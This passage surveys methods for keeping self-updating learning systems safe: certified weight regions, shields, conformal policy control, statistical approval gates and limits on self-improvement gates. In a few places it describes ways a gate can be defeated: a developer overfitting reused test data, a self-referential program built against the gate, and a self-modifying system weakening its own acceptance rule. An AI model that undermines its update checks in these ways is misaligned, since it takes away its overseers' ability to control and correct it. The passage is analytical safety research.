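A model with two weights shows how. Let the output be $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with inputs between 0 and 1, and require it to be at most 1. Both weights are currently 0.2. The worst input for positive weights is (1, 1), so the requirement is $w_1 + w_2 \le 1$. If the box extends $r_1$ and $r_2$ on either side of the current weights, its top corner meets the requirement when $r_1 + r_2 \le 0.6$. Making the box as large as possible means maximising

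$$\ln r_1 + \ln r_2 + \lambda\,(0.6 - r_1 - r_2)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily this expression penalizes using up the allowance. The method alternates between a primal step, which adjusts the box to increase the expression, and a dual step, which raises $\lambda$ if the box breaks the requirement and lowers it if there is room to spare. The values settle at $r_1 = r_2 = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 10/3$.

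For a neural network, interval arithmetic supplies the constraint. It passes ranges of weights through the layers, as in Abstract Gradient Training, whose developers include three of the authors. This costs up to four times as much as an ordinary evaluation. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses a smooth substitute, and a final check certifies the box for accuracy itself. (The paper prints both update steps with the wrong sign, but the final check would catch a bad box.)

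### What a box leaves out

The weights (0.8, 0.1) also meet the requirement in the example, but they lie outside the box, which stops at 0.5 in each direction. If the next task needs a large $w_1$, it is better to freeze $w_2$ and use the whole allowance for $w_1$, which can then reach 0.8.

A small sample of data from the next task can help identify which weights most need room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on a network that first learned two handwritten digits and then two more. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task averaged 20%. Using the sample to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze raised this to 73%. Choosing without a sample gave 39% at best, and results varied widely between runs. A box's size alone was also a poor guide to how well it suited the next task. The search kept enlarging the box by widening the ranges of weights with little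 influence on the output, but the best boxes for the next task appeared early. The developers therefore save several boxes during the search and pick one later.

The limit on average error applies to the whole population of cases, but the developer has only a sample. For each example in the sample, interval arithmetic gives the worst error that any model in the box could make, and the developer averages these errors. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the same margin as in the Seldonian safety test, which is 0.039 for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence. Because the average is a single measured number, the margin is the same as for testing one model, even though the result covers every model in the box.

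The examples used for the final check must not have been used to choose the box. The algorithm as printed computes the box from the task's training data, so a developer who follows it needs fresh data for the check. If she certifies ten candidate boxes on the same data and wants all ten results to hold, the margin rises to 0.051.

When the model learns a series of tasks, the developer computes a box for each task and keeps later updates inside the intersection of the boxes. For two boxes, the developer takes the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each weight. The intersection can only shrink as tasks are added. The probabilities of failure also add up, so five certificates at 95% confidence leave up to a 25% chance that at least one is wrong.

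Developers who keep some old data can instead compute a new box around the current weights for all tasks at once, which may give the weights more room to change. Doing this with 15,000 stored examples helped considerably in the digit experiments. But reusing the same examples to compute successive boxes weakens the statistical guarantee, just as a Seldonian safety test weakens when a developer keeps trying new candidates on it.

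### How much room the boxes leave in practice

Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues introduced the idea of confining weights to intervals in 2022 with InterContiNet. It starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the model reaches a target accuracy. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the intervals tend to collapse until the model can hardly learn, and InterContiNet needed learning rates ranging from $10^{-20}$ to 1,000. InterContiNet also doesn't account for the limited sample.

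On two tasks involving digits, the paper's own method took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training. Over five tasks, its accuracy was competitive with elastic weight consolidation, a popular method that penalises changes to important weights but gives no guarantee. These comparisons come from a team proposing a rival to InterContiNet, in a preprint that names no journal or conference.

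Only the digit experiments constrained a whole network, which had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. For colour photographs, hate speech and multilingual sentiment analysis, the researchers kept a large pretrained model frozen and updated a small classifier on top of it. The certified accuracies for the text tasks were high enough to be useful, but they cover changes to that classifier only. In a deep network, uncertainty in the early layers grows as it passes through the later ones, so the search lets the early layers change very little. A company that wants to retrain all the layers of a language model can't yet expect much from this method.

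### Safe on the old task

In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions determine which situations it meets, so updating the policy also changes the data used to measure its safety. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026, preprint) avoids this problem by checking every situation in which some action is dangerous.

An engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to danger in the next step. The method looks for a box of weights within which the policy's most likely action is safe in every situation where the rule marks an action unsafe. If three actions are safe and one is unsafe, a total probability above ¾ for the safe actions means that at least one of them has a probability above ¼, while the unsafe action has less than ¼. A system that always takes the most likely action therefore takes a safe one. With $k$ safe actions, the threshold is $k/(k+1)$.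 The method uses interval arithmetic to check that the total stays above this threshold for every policy in the box.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained a policy on one lake, updated it for a lake with holes in different places, and then returned it to the first lake:

| Update method | Dangerous situations handled safely | Attempts on the old lake without an unsafe move | Success on the new lake |
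|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are averages over ten runs on a grid of 16 squares. On a grid of 64 squares, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new lake.

The guarantee covers only the old lake, so the updated policy could still fall into one of the new holes. It also doesn't preserve the policy's skill at the old task. In a second game, where an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after an unconstrained update. The method also needs a finite list of situations and a correct rule for marking unsafe actions. Writing that rule requires knowing every way to get into danger in one step, but not a full model of the environment.

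### An unchanged file with changed behaviour

Companies often release language models with each weight rounded to one of 16 values, so it takes up only 4 bits. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, describes a way to store new knowledge in the gaps between these values. A separate file moves each weight, but only within the interval that rounds to the same value. Rounding the updated weights again with the original scale therefore gives back exactly the file that the company released and others may have certified.

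This doesn't preserve behaviour. Suppose a file stores the model's single weight rounded to the nearest 0.25, so a stored value of 0.5 stands for anything between 0.375 and 0.625. An update can move the working weight from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing the file, but the output at $x = 2$ rises from 1.0 to 1.2, above the limit of 1.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the updated model is a different function and don't claim that the original validation carries over to it. Their measurements justify this caution. The method taught models between 83% and 99% of a collection of new facts while the rounded weights stayed the same. Over one series of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. In another run, moving every weight back into its interval after training had gone wrong still left a useless model. The number format determines the box that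 the intervals form around the released weights, and nobody has certified the models inside it.

The owner can undo an update exactly by removing the separate file, and an auditor can confirm which release the updated model started from. However, the room for updates is limited. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues estimate that all updates together can hold between 2.3 and 3.4 times as much as the first one. Once that room is used up, the owner has to round the weights again. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this changed between 1% and 35% of the stored values, and the result is a new release that needs its own validation.

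### Proving that an update was of the permitted kind

A model's owner sometimes lets someone else update it. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the weights but show that the update stayed within an agreed class of changes. The class can limit how many weights changed, the rank of the change (roughly the number of independent patterns it combines), or its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

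For GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, the 1.7-megabyte proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. In separate tests on single blocks of weights, the rank and sparsity checks each rejected all 500 updates that broke the rules.

The norm check, as printed in this preprint, doesn't work. It adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times, and accepts the update if every total is within a threshold. With a permitted norm of $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability of 0.005 used in the experiments, the threshold is $4.4\varepsilon$. An update that changes a single weight by $4\varepsilon$ always passes, because every total is plus or minus $4\varepsilon$, but according to the theorem the check should exclude norms above about $1.35\varepsilon$. The proof sketch uses an upper limit on the probability of a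 large total as if it were a lower limit. Shang and colleagues report that the check rejected 498 of 500 updates with a norm of $1.5\varepsilon$, but the printed threshold would reject only about one in eight, so they presumably used a stricter one.

Shang and colleagues point out that even a correct check of this kind verifies the change to the model, not its behaviour. In the one-weight model, the update from 0.4 to 0.52 was small but still broke the output limit. The proof becomes much more useful if every permitted update keeps the weights within a certified region. Every weight within 0.1 of 0.4 meets the output limit, so a valid proof that the update was no larger than 0.1 would also show that the new model meets it.

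### Checking each prediction against the old model

The guarantee can apply to the model's outputs instead of its weights. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) keeps the old network's weights frozen and lets a learned module adjust the numbers that pass between its layers. For each batch of predictions, a checker computes how far the adjustment could move the final probabilities. It releases the adjusted predictions only if every class keeps at least a fraction $e^{-H}$ of the probability the old model gave it. Otherwise the system uses the old model's predictions.

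With $H = 0.1$, the rule keeps a class that had a probability of 80% between 72.4% and 81.9%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the learned module, so developers can retrain that module as often as they like. Small changes can't accumulate, because the comparison is always with the same frozen model. But the rule limits corrections to the old model's mistakes as well as damage to its correct answers. It also allows the top class to change when two probabilities are close, so a class at 49% can overtake one at 51%.

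In the main experiment, a network classified scientific papers using the citations between them. The adjustments reduced its average prediction loss by 0.0065, which corresponds to a relative increase of about 0.65% in the probability of the right answer. Each batch took 1.42 times as long as with the old model alone. A simpler method that corrected only the final probabilities, under the same floor, reduced the loss by 0.0056 and took 1.25 times as long as the old model. The internal adjustments therefore added little over the simpler method in this test. The result comes from a preprint with no named venue.

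### Shields and the physics they assume

In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed the shield, a component that checks each action a learner selects and replaces any that would violate the specification. The shield doesn't contain the learner's weights, so a proof about the shield still holds after any update to them.

An algorithm builds the shield from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. It treats the two as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and computes the set of situations from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe forever. The shield then permits only actions that are sure to keep the system in that set.

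Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second and decides once a second whether to coast or brake. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. Coasting for a second uses up 20 metres, so the shield allows coasting only if the wall is at least 60 metres away. The learner can choose freely beyond that distance, and the car cannot hit the wall however badly the learner is trained.

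This argument depends on the braking figure. On a wet road the car might manage only 4 metres per second squared, which raises the stopping distance to 50 metres. At 60 metres the shield still allows the car to coast. The car then has 40 metres left, brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. The proof about the shield is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car can manage on this road.

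Nathan Fulton and André Platzer addressed this problem, also in 2018, with a method they called justified speculative control. A theorem prover first establishes which actions are safe under a model of the physics. While the system runs, a monitor compares what happens with the model's predictions. As long as the two agree, the learner may choose only actions proven safe. If they disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try other actions to get back to conditions that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer demonstrated the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control.

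A monitor can detect that a model is wrong only after measurements differ from the model's predictions. In the example, the model predicts that the car's speed after one second of braking will be 15 metres per second, but the monitor measures 16. By then the wall is 22 metres away and the car needs 32 metres to stop. Designers can protect against this by assuming weaker brakes from the start. A shield designed for braking at 4 metres per second squared prevents the car from coasting once the wall is less than 70 metres away. This is safe on both roads, but makes the car brake earlier than necessary on the dry one.

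Anisimov and colleagues raise a different objection, that a shield can hide what the learner has forgotten. If an update makes the learner stop avoiding unsafe actions on its own, the shield intervenes more often and the whole system still looks safe. Developers can detect this by counting the interventions. The forgetting matters most if somebody later uses the same learner without the shield, or in an environment where the shield's model is wrong.

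### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from a safe one

Few people could write a model of the environment for a system that designs proteins or answers medical questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026; ICML) replaces that model with records of a policy already known to be safe enough.

Write $\pi_0(a)$ for the probability that the safe policy takes action $a$, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ for the new policy's probability. The system acts on a mixture that limits the ratio between the two:

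$$\pi_\beta(a) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big)$$

A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a very large $\beta$ gives the new policy. Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. With $\beta = 1$ the mixture chooses B a third of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ it chooses B half the time.

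The method estimates the risk of each mixture from the old records. Suppose A never causes harm, B causes harm in one case out of five, and the user tolerates harm in up to 10% of cases. Among 100 records of the safe policy, ten involve B, and two of those involve harm. To estimate the risk at $\beta = 2$, the method counts each B record five times, because the mixture chooses B five times as often, and gives the A records correspondingly less weight. This gives an estimate of exactly 10%. The method then adds one imaginary harmful case with the largest possible weight, to allow for the next case, whose outcome is still unknown. That raises the estimate to 14.3%, so the method rejects $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 1$ the adjusted estimate is 9.7%, which is acceptable. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the imaginary case would barely change the estimate, and the system could use a $\beta$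 of almost 2.

The search starts from the safe end and stops at the first $\beta$ that fails. Prinster and colleagues prove that for a tolerance of $\rho$ and harm measured from 0 to 1, the resulting policy satisfies

$$\text{expected harm} \;\le\; \rho + \max(\rho,\, 1-\rho)\,s$$

where $s$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ depends on any single record. If replacing a record changes $\beta$ by 2% on average, a tolerance of 10% becomes a guarantee of 11.8%. The theorem uses exact weights for the records, which take too long to compute when several policies have produced them, so the working version estimates them. Its guarantee is therefore approximate.

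In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method kept the violation rate near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Tolerances that high make sense when a violation only wastes an attempt, but results at those tolerances are little evidence of how well the method would work at the levels an aircraft or a hospital would need.

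The environment has to stay the same, although the user doesn't have to describe how it works. If B began to cause harm in two cases out of five, the mixture with $\beta = 1$ would cause harm in 13% of cases even though the old records still supported it. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so it allows a policy that is harmless for most patients but often harmful for a few.

### What each approach costs

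| | What may change | What must stay true | Cost per update | Room left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying each version | All weights | The specification still fits the system's use | A new proof, taking seconds to hours | Any model that the verifier can prove safe |
| Certified region | Weights inside the region | The data or safety rule behind the region is still right | Clipping the weights | Shrinks as the region has to protect more tasks |
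| Shield | The whole learner | The model of the environment is correct | None, but a check on every action | Any behaviour that the shield permits |
| Conformal policy control | The whole learner | The old policy is safe enough and the situations come from the same source | A new calibration and extra sampling | Grows with the number of records |

The choice of method depends partly on how often the system learns. A manufacturer that releases an update every three months can wait hours for a proof, so it can verify each version, which leaves the most freedom in training. A controller that learns from every flight needs a region or a shield that was verified beforehand, because it can't wait for a new proof after each update.

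The choice of method also depends on the property being protected. A shield suits hazards that depend on physical quantities such as distance and speed, because engineers can model these and sensors can check them. It can't easily protect a classifier's accuracy on an earlier task, since no single output shows whether accuracy has fallen. A certified region can protect that accuracy, but only for networks small enough that the region leaves useful room for updates. The two methods also work well together. A car could keep its vision network inside a certified region while a shield limits its speed, though the shield would still rely on the vision network to measure the distance to the wall.

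## How far a gate can be trusted over many updates

If a sound verifier checks every version of a system, mistakes can't accumulate, because it never accepts a bad version. But many gates are statistical. They try each proposed model on test data and occasionally accept a harmful one. If a gate has a 1% chance of accepting any given harmful update, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent harmful proposals is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 500 such proposals, the chance is over 99%.

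### Spreading an error budget over updates

A developer can instead fix the total chance of error and give each update a share of it. For a total of 5% over 100 planned updates, each test may have an error probability of 0.05%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

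If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the shares can shrink over time. One choice for the $n$th update is

$$\delta_n = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \cdot \frac{0.05}{n^2}$$

These shares add up to 5% over infinitely many updates, because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$.

The required margin grows slowly under this schedule. The Seldonian safety test needed a margin of 0.039 for a single candidate with 1,000 test cases. With the same number of test cases, the first update needs a margin of 0.042 and the thousandth needs 0.093. If a harmful mistake may occur in at most 10% of cases, the thousandth candidate has to keep its measured rate below 0.7%, which is hard. Testing that candidate on about 5,800 cases brings the margin back to 0.039.

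### Reusing the same test data

These figures assume new test cases for every update. In medicine, a doctor may have to confirm each case, so developers are tempted to test many updates on the same data. The developer then learns from each result which changes score well on that data, and later updates can fit its quirks.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who exploits this. Four of the six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The starting model was the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, and the gate tested them all on the same 100 cases, allowing a 10% chance of error each time. Whenever the gate approved a change, the developer pushed further in the same direction.

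The gate approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the gate's estimate of the improvement in AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

The gate can limit what the developer learns by revealing only whether it approved each change. Before the fifteenth update, the developer has seen one of $2^{14}$ possible sequences of yes-or-no answers. Any strategy for 15 updates is therefore a tree of at most 32,767 possible tests, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them protects even against a developer who is trying to cheat. For an error rate measured on 800 cases, with a total error probability of 10%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.089 for all 32,767 tests and 0.038 for a single test.

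Most of those 32,767 tests never take place, so the correction is stricter than it needs to be. Feng and colleagues recover some of the loss by passing a test's share of the budget on to later tests when the gate approves an update. This is safe because the guarantee only limits the chance of making at least one error. If the approval was right, that test's share wasn't needed, and if it was wrong, the error has already happened.

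In a second simulation, an honest developer retrained a model as new data arrived and could submit up to 15 updates. The plain correction approved two of them on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and methods that also accounted for the similarity between models approved 5 to 5.5. All these methods kept the chance of a bad approval to 10% in the adversarial simulation.

### Small losses that pass every test

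A gate can also let a model get worse without making any statistical errors. Suppose the gate accepts any update that is at most slightly worse than the current model on one measure and better on another. Each accepted update becomes the standard for the next, so many small losses can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", which can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

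*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports simulations of several approval policies for a diagnostic model, with 50 runs for each scenario. The simulations measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could lose up to 0.05 on one measure if it improved the other.

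In one scenario, every proposal was worse than the current model by 0.025 on one measure and better by 0.0125 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Two such updates leave both measures 0.0125 lower, even though each update is acceptable by the rule. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. In a third, every proposal was a large improvement. The table gives the sensitivity under each policy:

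| Policy | Steady decline (final) | Rises and falls (final) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

Comparing each proposal with the latest model allowed bio-creep in the first scenario. Comparing with the first model prevented it but did badly in the second scenario, because a model that had improved a great deal could lose most of its gains and still beat the original. The error-budget policy, which compares each proposal with every model approved so far, avoided both failures but approved improvements more slowly.

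That policy allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. A test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window, so over 150 rounds the policy permits about two bad approvals on average. With an infinitely long window, the budget would never refill, and the gate would eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

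The error-budget policy also failed when the ranking of the models kept changing. Keeping the first model gave a final sensitivity of 0.773, compared with 0.633 under the error budget, because bad updates looked good when they were tested. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that sequential testing in general controls the error rate only if all the data come from one unchanging source.

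### A ceiling on useful updates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded while accepting an unlimited number of useful updates. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th proposal if it is unsafe, and $u_n$ the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. The two requirements are

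$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} u_n = \infty$$

The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe updates look somewhat alike, so an unsafe update can produce any test result that a safe one can. A standard inequality then gives $u_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}$, where $\beta$ is less than 1 and both constants depend on how far apart the two groups are. A stricter gate must therefore reject more safe updates too.

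Suppose the gate scores each update. The scores of unsafe updates follow a bell curve, and those of safe updates follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. The inequality then holds with $\beta = 2/3$ and $C = 2.72$. If the developer sets $\delta_n = 0.01/n^2$, the total risk is 0.016 and the $u_n$ add up to at most 0.45. So even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average, however long it ran.

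This result covers risk schedules that fall at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that a schedule such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, which falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, may satisfy both requirements. A second theorem therefore gives a limit for any finite number of updates $N$ and risk budget $B$. When the scores follow bell curves with separation $\Delta$, the largest number of safe updates the gate can expect to accept is

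$$N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For a million updates, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each unsafe update may have a one-in-a-million chance of acceptance. Since $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6}) = -4.75$, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 above the average safe score. Only 0.0087% of safe updates score that high, so the gate accepts about 87 in a million.

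A budget of 1 is lenient. It allowed a 63% chance of at least one bad approval in the opening example, where 100 proposals each carried a 1% risk.

The result depends heavily on the separation, which a gate may be able to increase. If the overlap comes from noise in the tests, the gate can average the scores of $k$ independent tests, which increases the separation by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. For a million updates, 23 tests per update would raise the acceptance rate from 0.0087% to 52%. Under the stricter schedule of $0.01/n^2$, the millionth update would need only 59 tests for an acceptance rate of about one half. Both requirements can hold if the number of tests can grow slowly in this way.

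Scrivens argues that combining classifiers doesn't help because the combination is itself a classifier. This is true when the classifiers all use the same information, but new information changes the separation between safe and unsafe updates. More tests would not help if some unsafe updates behave exactly like safe ones in every available test. Scrivens cites measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three systems. At those separations, a gate would need thousands of independent tests per update to reach a 50% acceptance rate.

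### What the verifier's half million assumes

Scrivens contrasts the 87 updates with about 500,000 for a verifier that never accepts an unsafe update. The verifier starts from weights $\theta_0$ that are known to be safe by some margin $m$, such as the distance a robot keeps from obstacles. If moving the weights by a distance $d$ can change the robot's path by at most $Ld$, then all weights within $m/L$ of $\theta_0$ are safe. The verifier accepts an update if the new weights are within that distance.

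The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of all updates. In the experiments, it accepted 35% for a version of GPT-2 and 29% for a small controller, which would give about 352,000 and 286,000 accepted updates per million. These are still far more than 87, but the two totals measure different things. The ball stays centred on $\theta_0$, so a million accepted updates can't take the model further from its starting point than a single update can. In the one-weight model, a gate that accepts every weight between 0.3 and 0.5 could approve changes within that range forever without the weight ever reaching 0.6.

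For language models, the ball may be very small. By Scrivens's own calculations for four transformer designs, it holds between 2.3 and 11.6 training steps, with the fewest for the largest model. To train beyond it, the developer has to prove that a new centre is safe and measure its margin, which is the demanding step the ball was meant to avoid.

The zero errors in the GPT-2 experiment are also weaker support than they appear. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. The constant $L$ was an estimate with a safety factor of five, not a proven limit. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimate of 0.168 gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the size of the starting weights, so the experiment used 2.53. If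 any of the eight unsafe changes was 97 or shorter, the estimate was too low.

Checking the distance from $\theta_0$ is also classification, since the gate computes one number from the weights and compares it with a threshold. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this check because no unsafe update lies close to $\theta_0$, so the assumption that safe and unsafe updates overlap is false for this number. The theorem therefore limits gates whose evidence does not separate safe updates from unsafe ones, and a proof is one way to separate them.

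### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Even an ideal gate with unlimited test data has another limit if updates can be arbitrary programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that always reaches a decision and try to make it both sound and complete, so that it accepts exactly the updates that are improvements. Under their simple measure of quality, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

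Let the current program score 0. A proposed program $q$ contains a copy of the gate and runs it on its own code, then does the opposite of what the gate's decision would justify:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q \end{cases}$$

The program $q$ scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either approves a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The same construction also makes a gate fail when it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals.

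The theorem also rules out a randomized gate that is right at least two thirds of the time on every input. A deterministic program could try all of that gate's possible coin flips and take the more likely answer, which would make the program a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret can stop an attacker from building $q$, but the gate still fails on some program.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. Their additions include the explicit candidate, an analysis of repeated updates and a way to recover the guarantee.

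### What a time limit restores

The gate can avoid this problem by considering a fixed number of proposals, running each for at most $T$ steps and scoring it on what it did in that time. It then always finishes, and it finds an improvement in this bounded score if any of the proposals offers one. The self-referential program no longer causes trouble, because running the gate inside itself would require simulating up to $T$ steps for each of several programs. It can't finish that within $T$ steps, so it scores 0.

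However, the guarantee now concerns the bounded score, which can move in the opposite direction from the true one. Suppose there are six tasks, and the first program solves all of them correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another:

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
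| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the bounded score rises each time. This can happen without anyone attacking the gate or referring to its code. Comparing the latest model with the first would expose the decline in bio-creep, but here it would show an improvement from 0 to 3. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal that the updates had destroyed slow but correct answers.

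### Sound gates that reject some good updates

The impossibility theorem rules out gates that are both sound and complete for all programs, but not gates that are only sound. A gate that rejects every update is sound but useless. A better gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a fixed checker can confirm. Checking the proof is easy, though the proposer may find it hard to produce.

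Such a gate must reject the self-referential program, because accepting it would be an error, and so the gate misses an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that a new program is better than one that never produces an answer requires proving that the old one will run forever, and no proof system can do this for every such program.

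It may not matter in practice that a gate misses infinitely many improvements, because developers can choose to propose updates that are easy to prove. The theorem also doesn't apply to many of the systems that verifiers handle. An ordinary feed-forward network always stops after a fixed number of operations, so for ReLU networks and linear specifications the only obstacle to verification is computing time.

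### Limiting what the system can become

Statistical gates have their own weakness when a system can enlarge the set of models it chooses from. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider systems that may change their own architecture, features or learning rules. PAC learning requires one number of examples to be enough for every data source. They conclude that this remains possible only if the set of all models the system could reach through its changes has a finite VC dimension.

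One example is a classifier that uses the sign of a polynomial. If a system changes only how it searches for good coefficients, it stays within the same set of models. But if it also raises the degree whenever this improves its results, it can eventually fit any labels on any number of points. Each increase may look justified, but without a limit on the degree, no fixed number of examples is enough to learn reliably from every data source.

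Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. Before looking at the validation data, the developer fixes a set of permitted models with limited capacity, and uses uniform convergence to calculate a margin $\varepsilon$ for the whole set. The system may adopt a new model only if it comes from the permitted set and if

$$\text{measured error}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \text{measured error}_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

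The term $2\varepsilon$ allows for an error of $\varepsilon$ in each measurement, so every accepted update lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The developer can reuse the same validation data as often as she likes, without dividing an error budget among the updates, because the margin already covers every model the system could propose.

The drawback is a high threshold. For about a million permitted models and 99% confidence, 3,833 examples give an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. With $\tau = 0.01$, an update must lower the measured error by 11 percentage points. Lowering that requirement to two points means reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.005, which takes about 383,000 examples. Large neural networks would need far more examples, as in the earlier bounds for the digit network.

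The rule also limits the number of updates. If the first model has an error of 30% and the best permitted model has 10%, there can be at most 20 improvements of one percentage point or more. No gate can meet Scrivens's demand for infinitely many accepted updates when the task is fixed and each update must bring a minimum gain. A system may stop updating because it has little left to gain.

The guarantee covers average error on data from one unchanging source, and it depends on the gate staying in place. Wang and colleagues point out that a system free to modify its own acceptance rule may have reason to weaken it. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the last gate.

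### Machines that prove their own changes

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. A built-in program searches for proofs, and the machine makes a change only after proving that making the change now leads to higher expected utility than continuing to search.

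Schmidhuber argued that any change a Gödel machine makes is the best choice its axioms can justify, because the alternative, continuing to search, includes the chance of finding something better later. As with a shield, the proof is only as good as the description of the environment it relies on. Moser and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as a gate that is sound by construction and must therefore miss infinitely many improvements.

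Another difficulty arises when the new version will make its own decisions by proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved in some formal theory $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only on proofs of safety, and whatever $T$ proves is true, so its actions will be safe.

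The agent can't prove the second step within $T$. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that, for any theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the theory on the left proves the statement on the right. So the agent can prove "if $T$ proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. To approve its successor, it would have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

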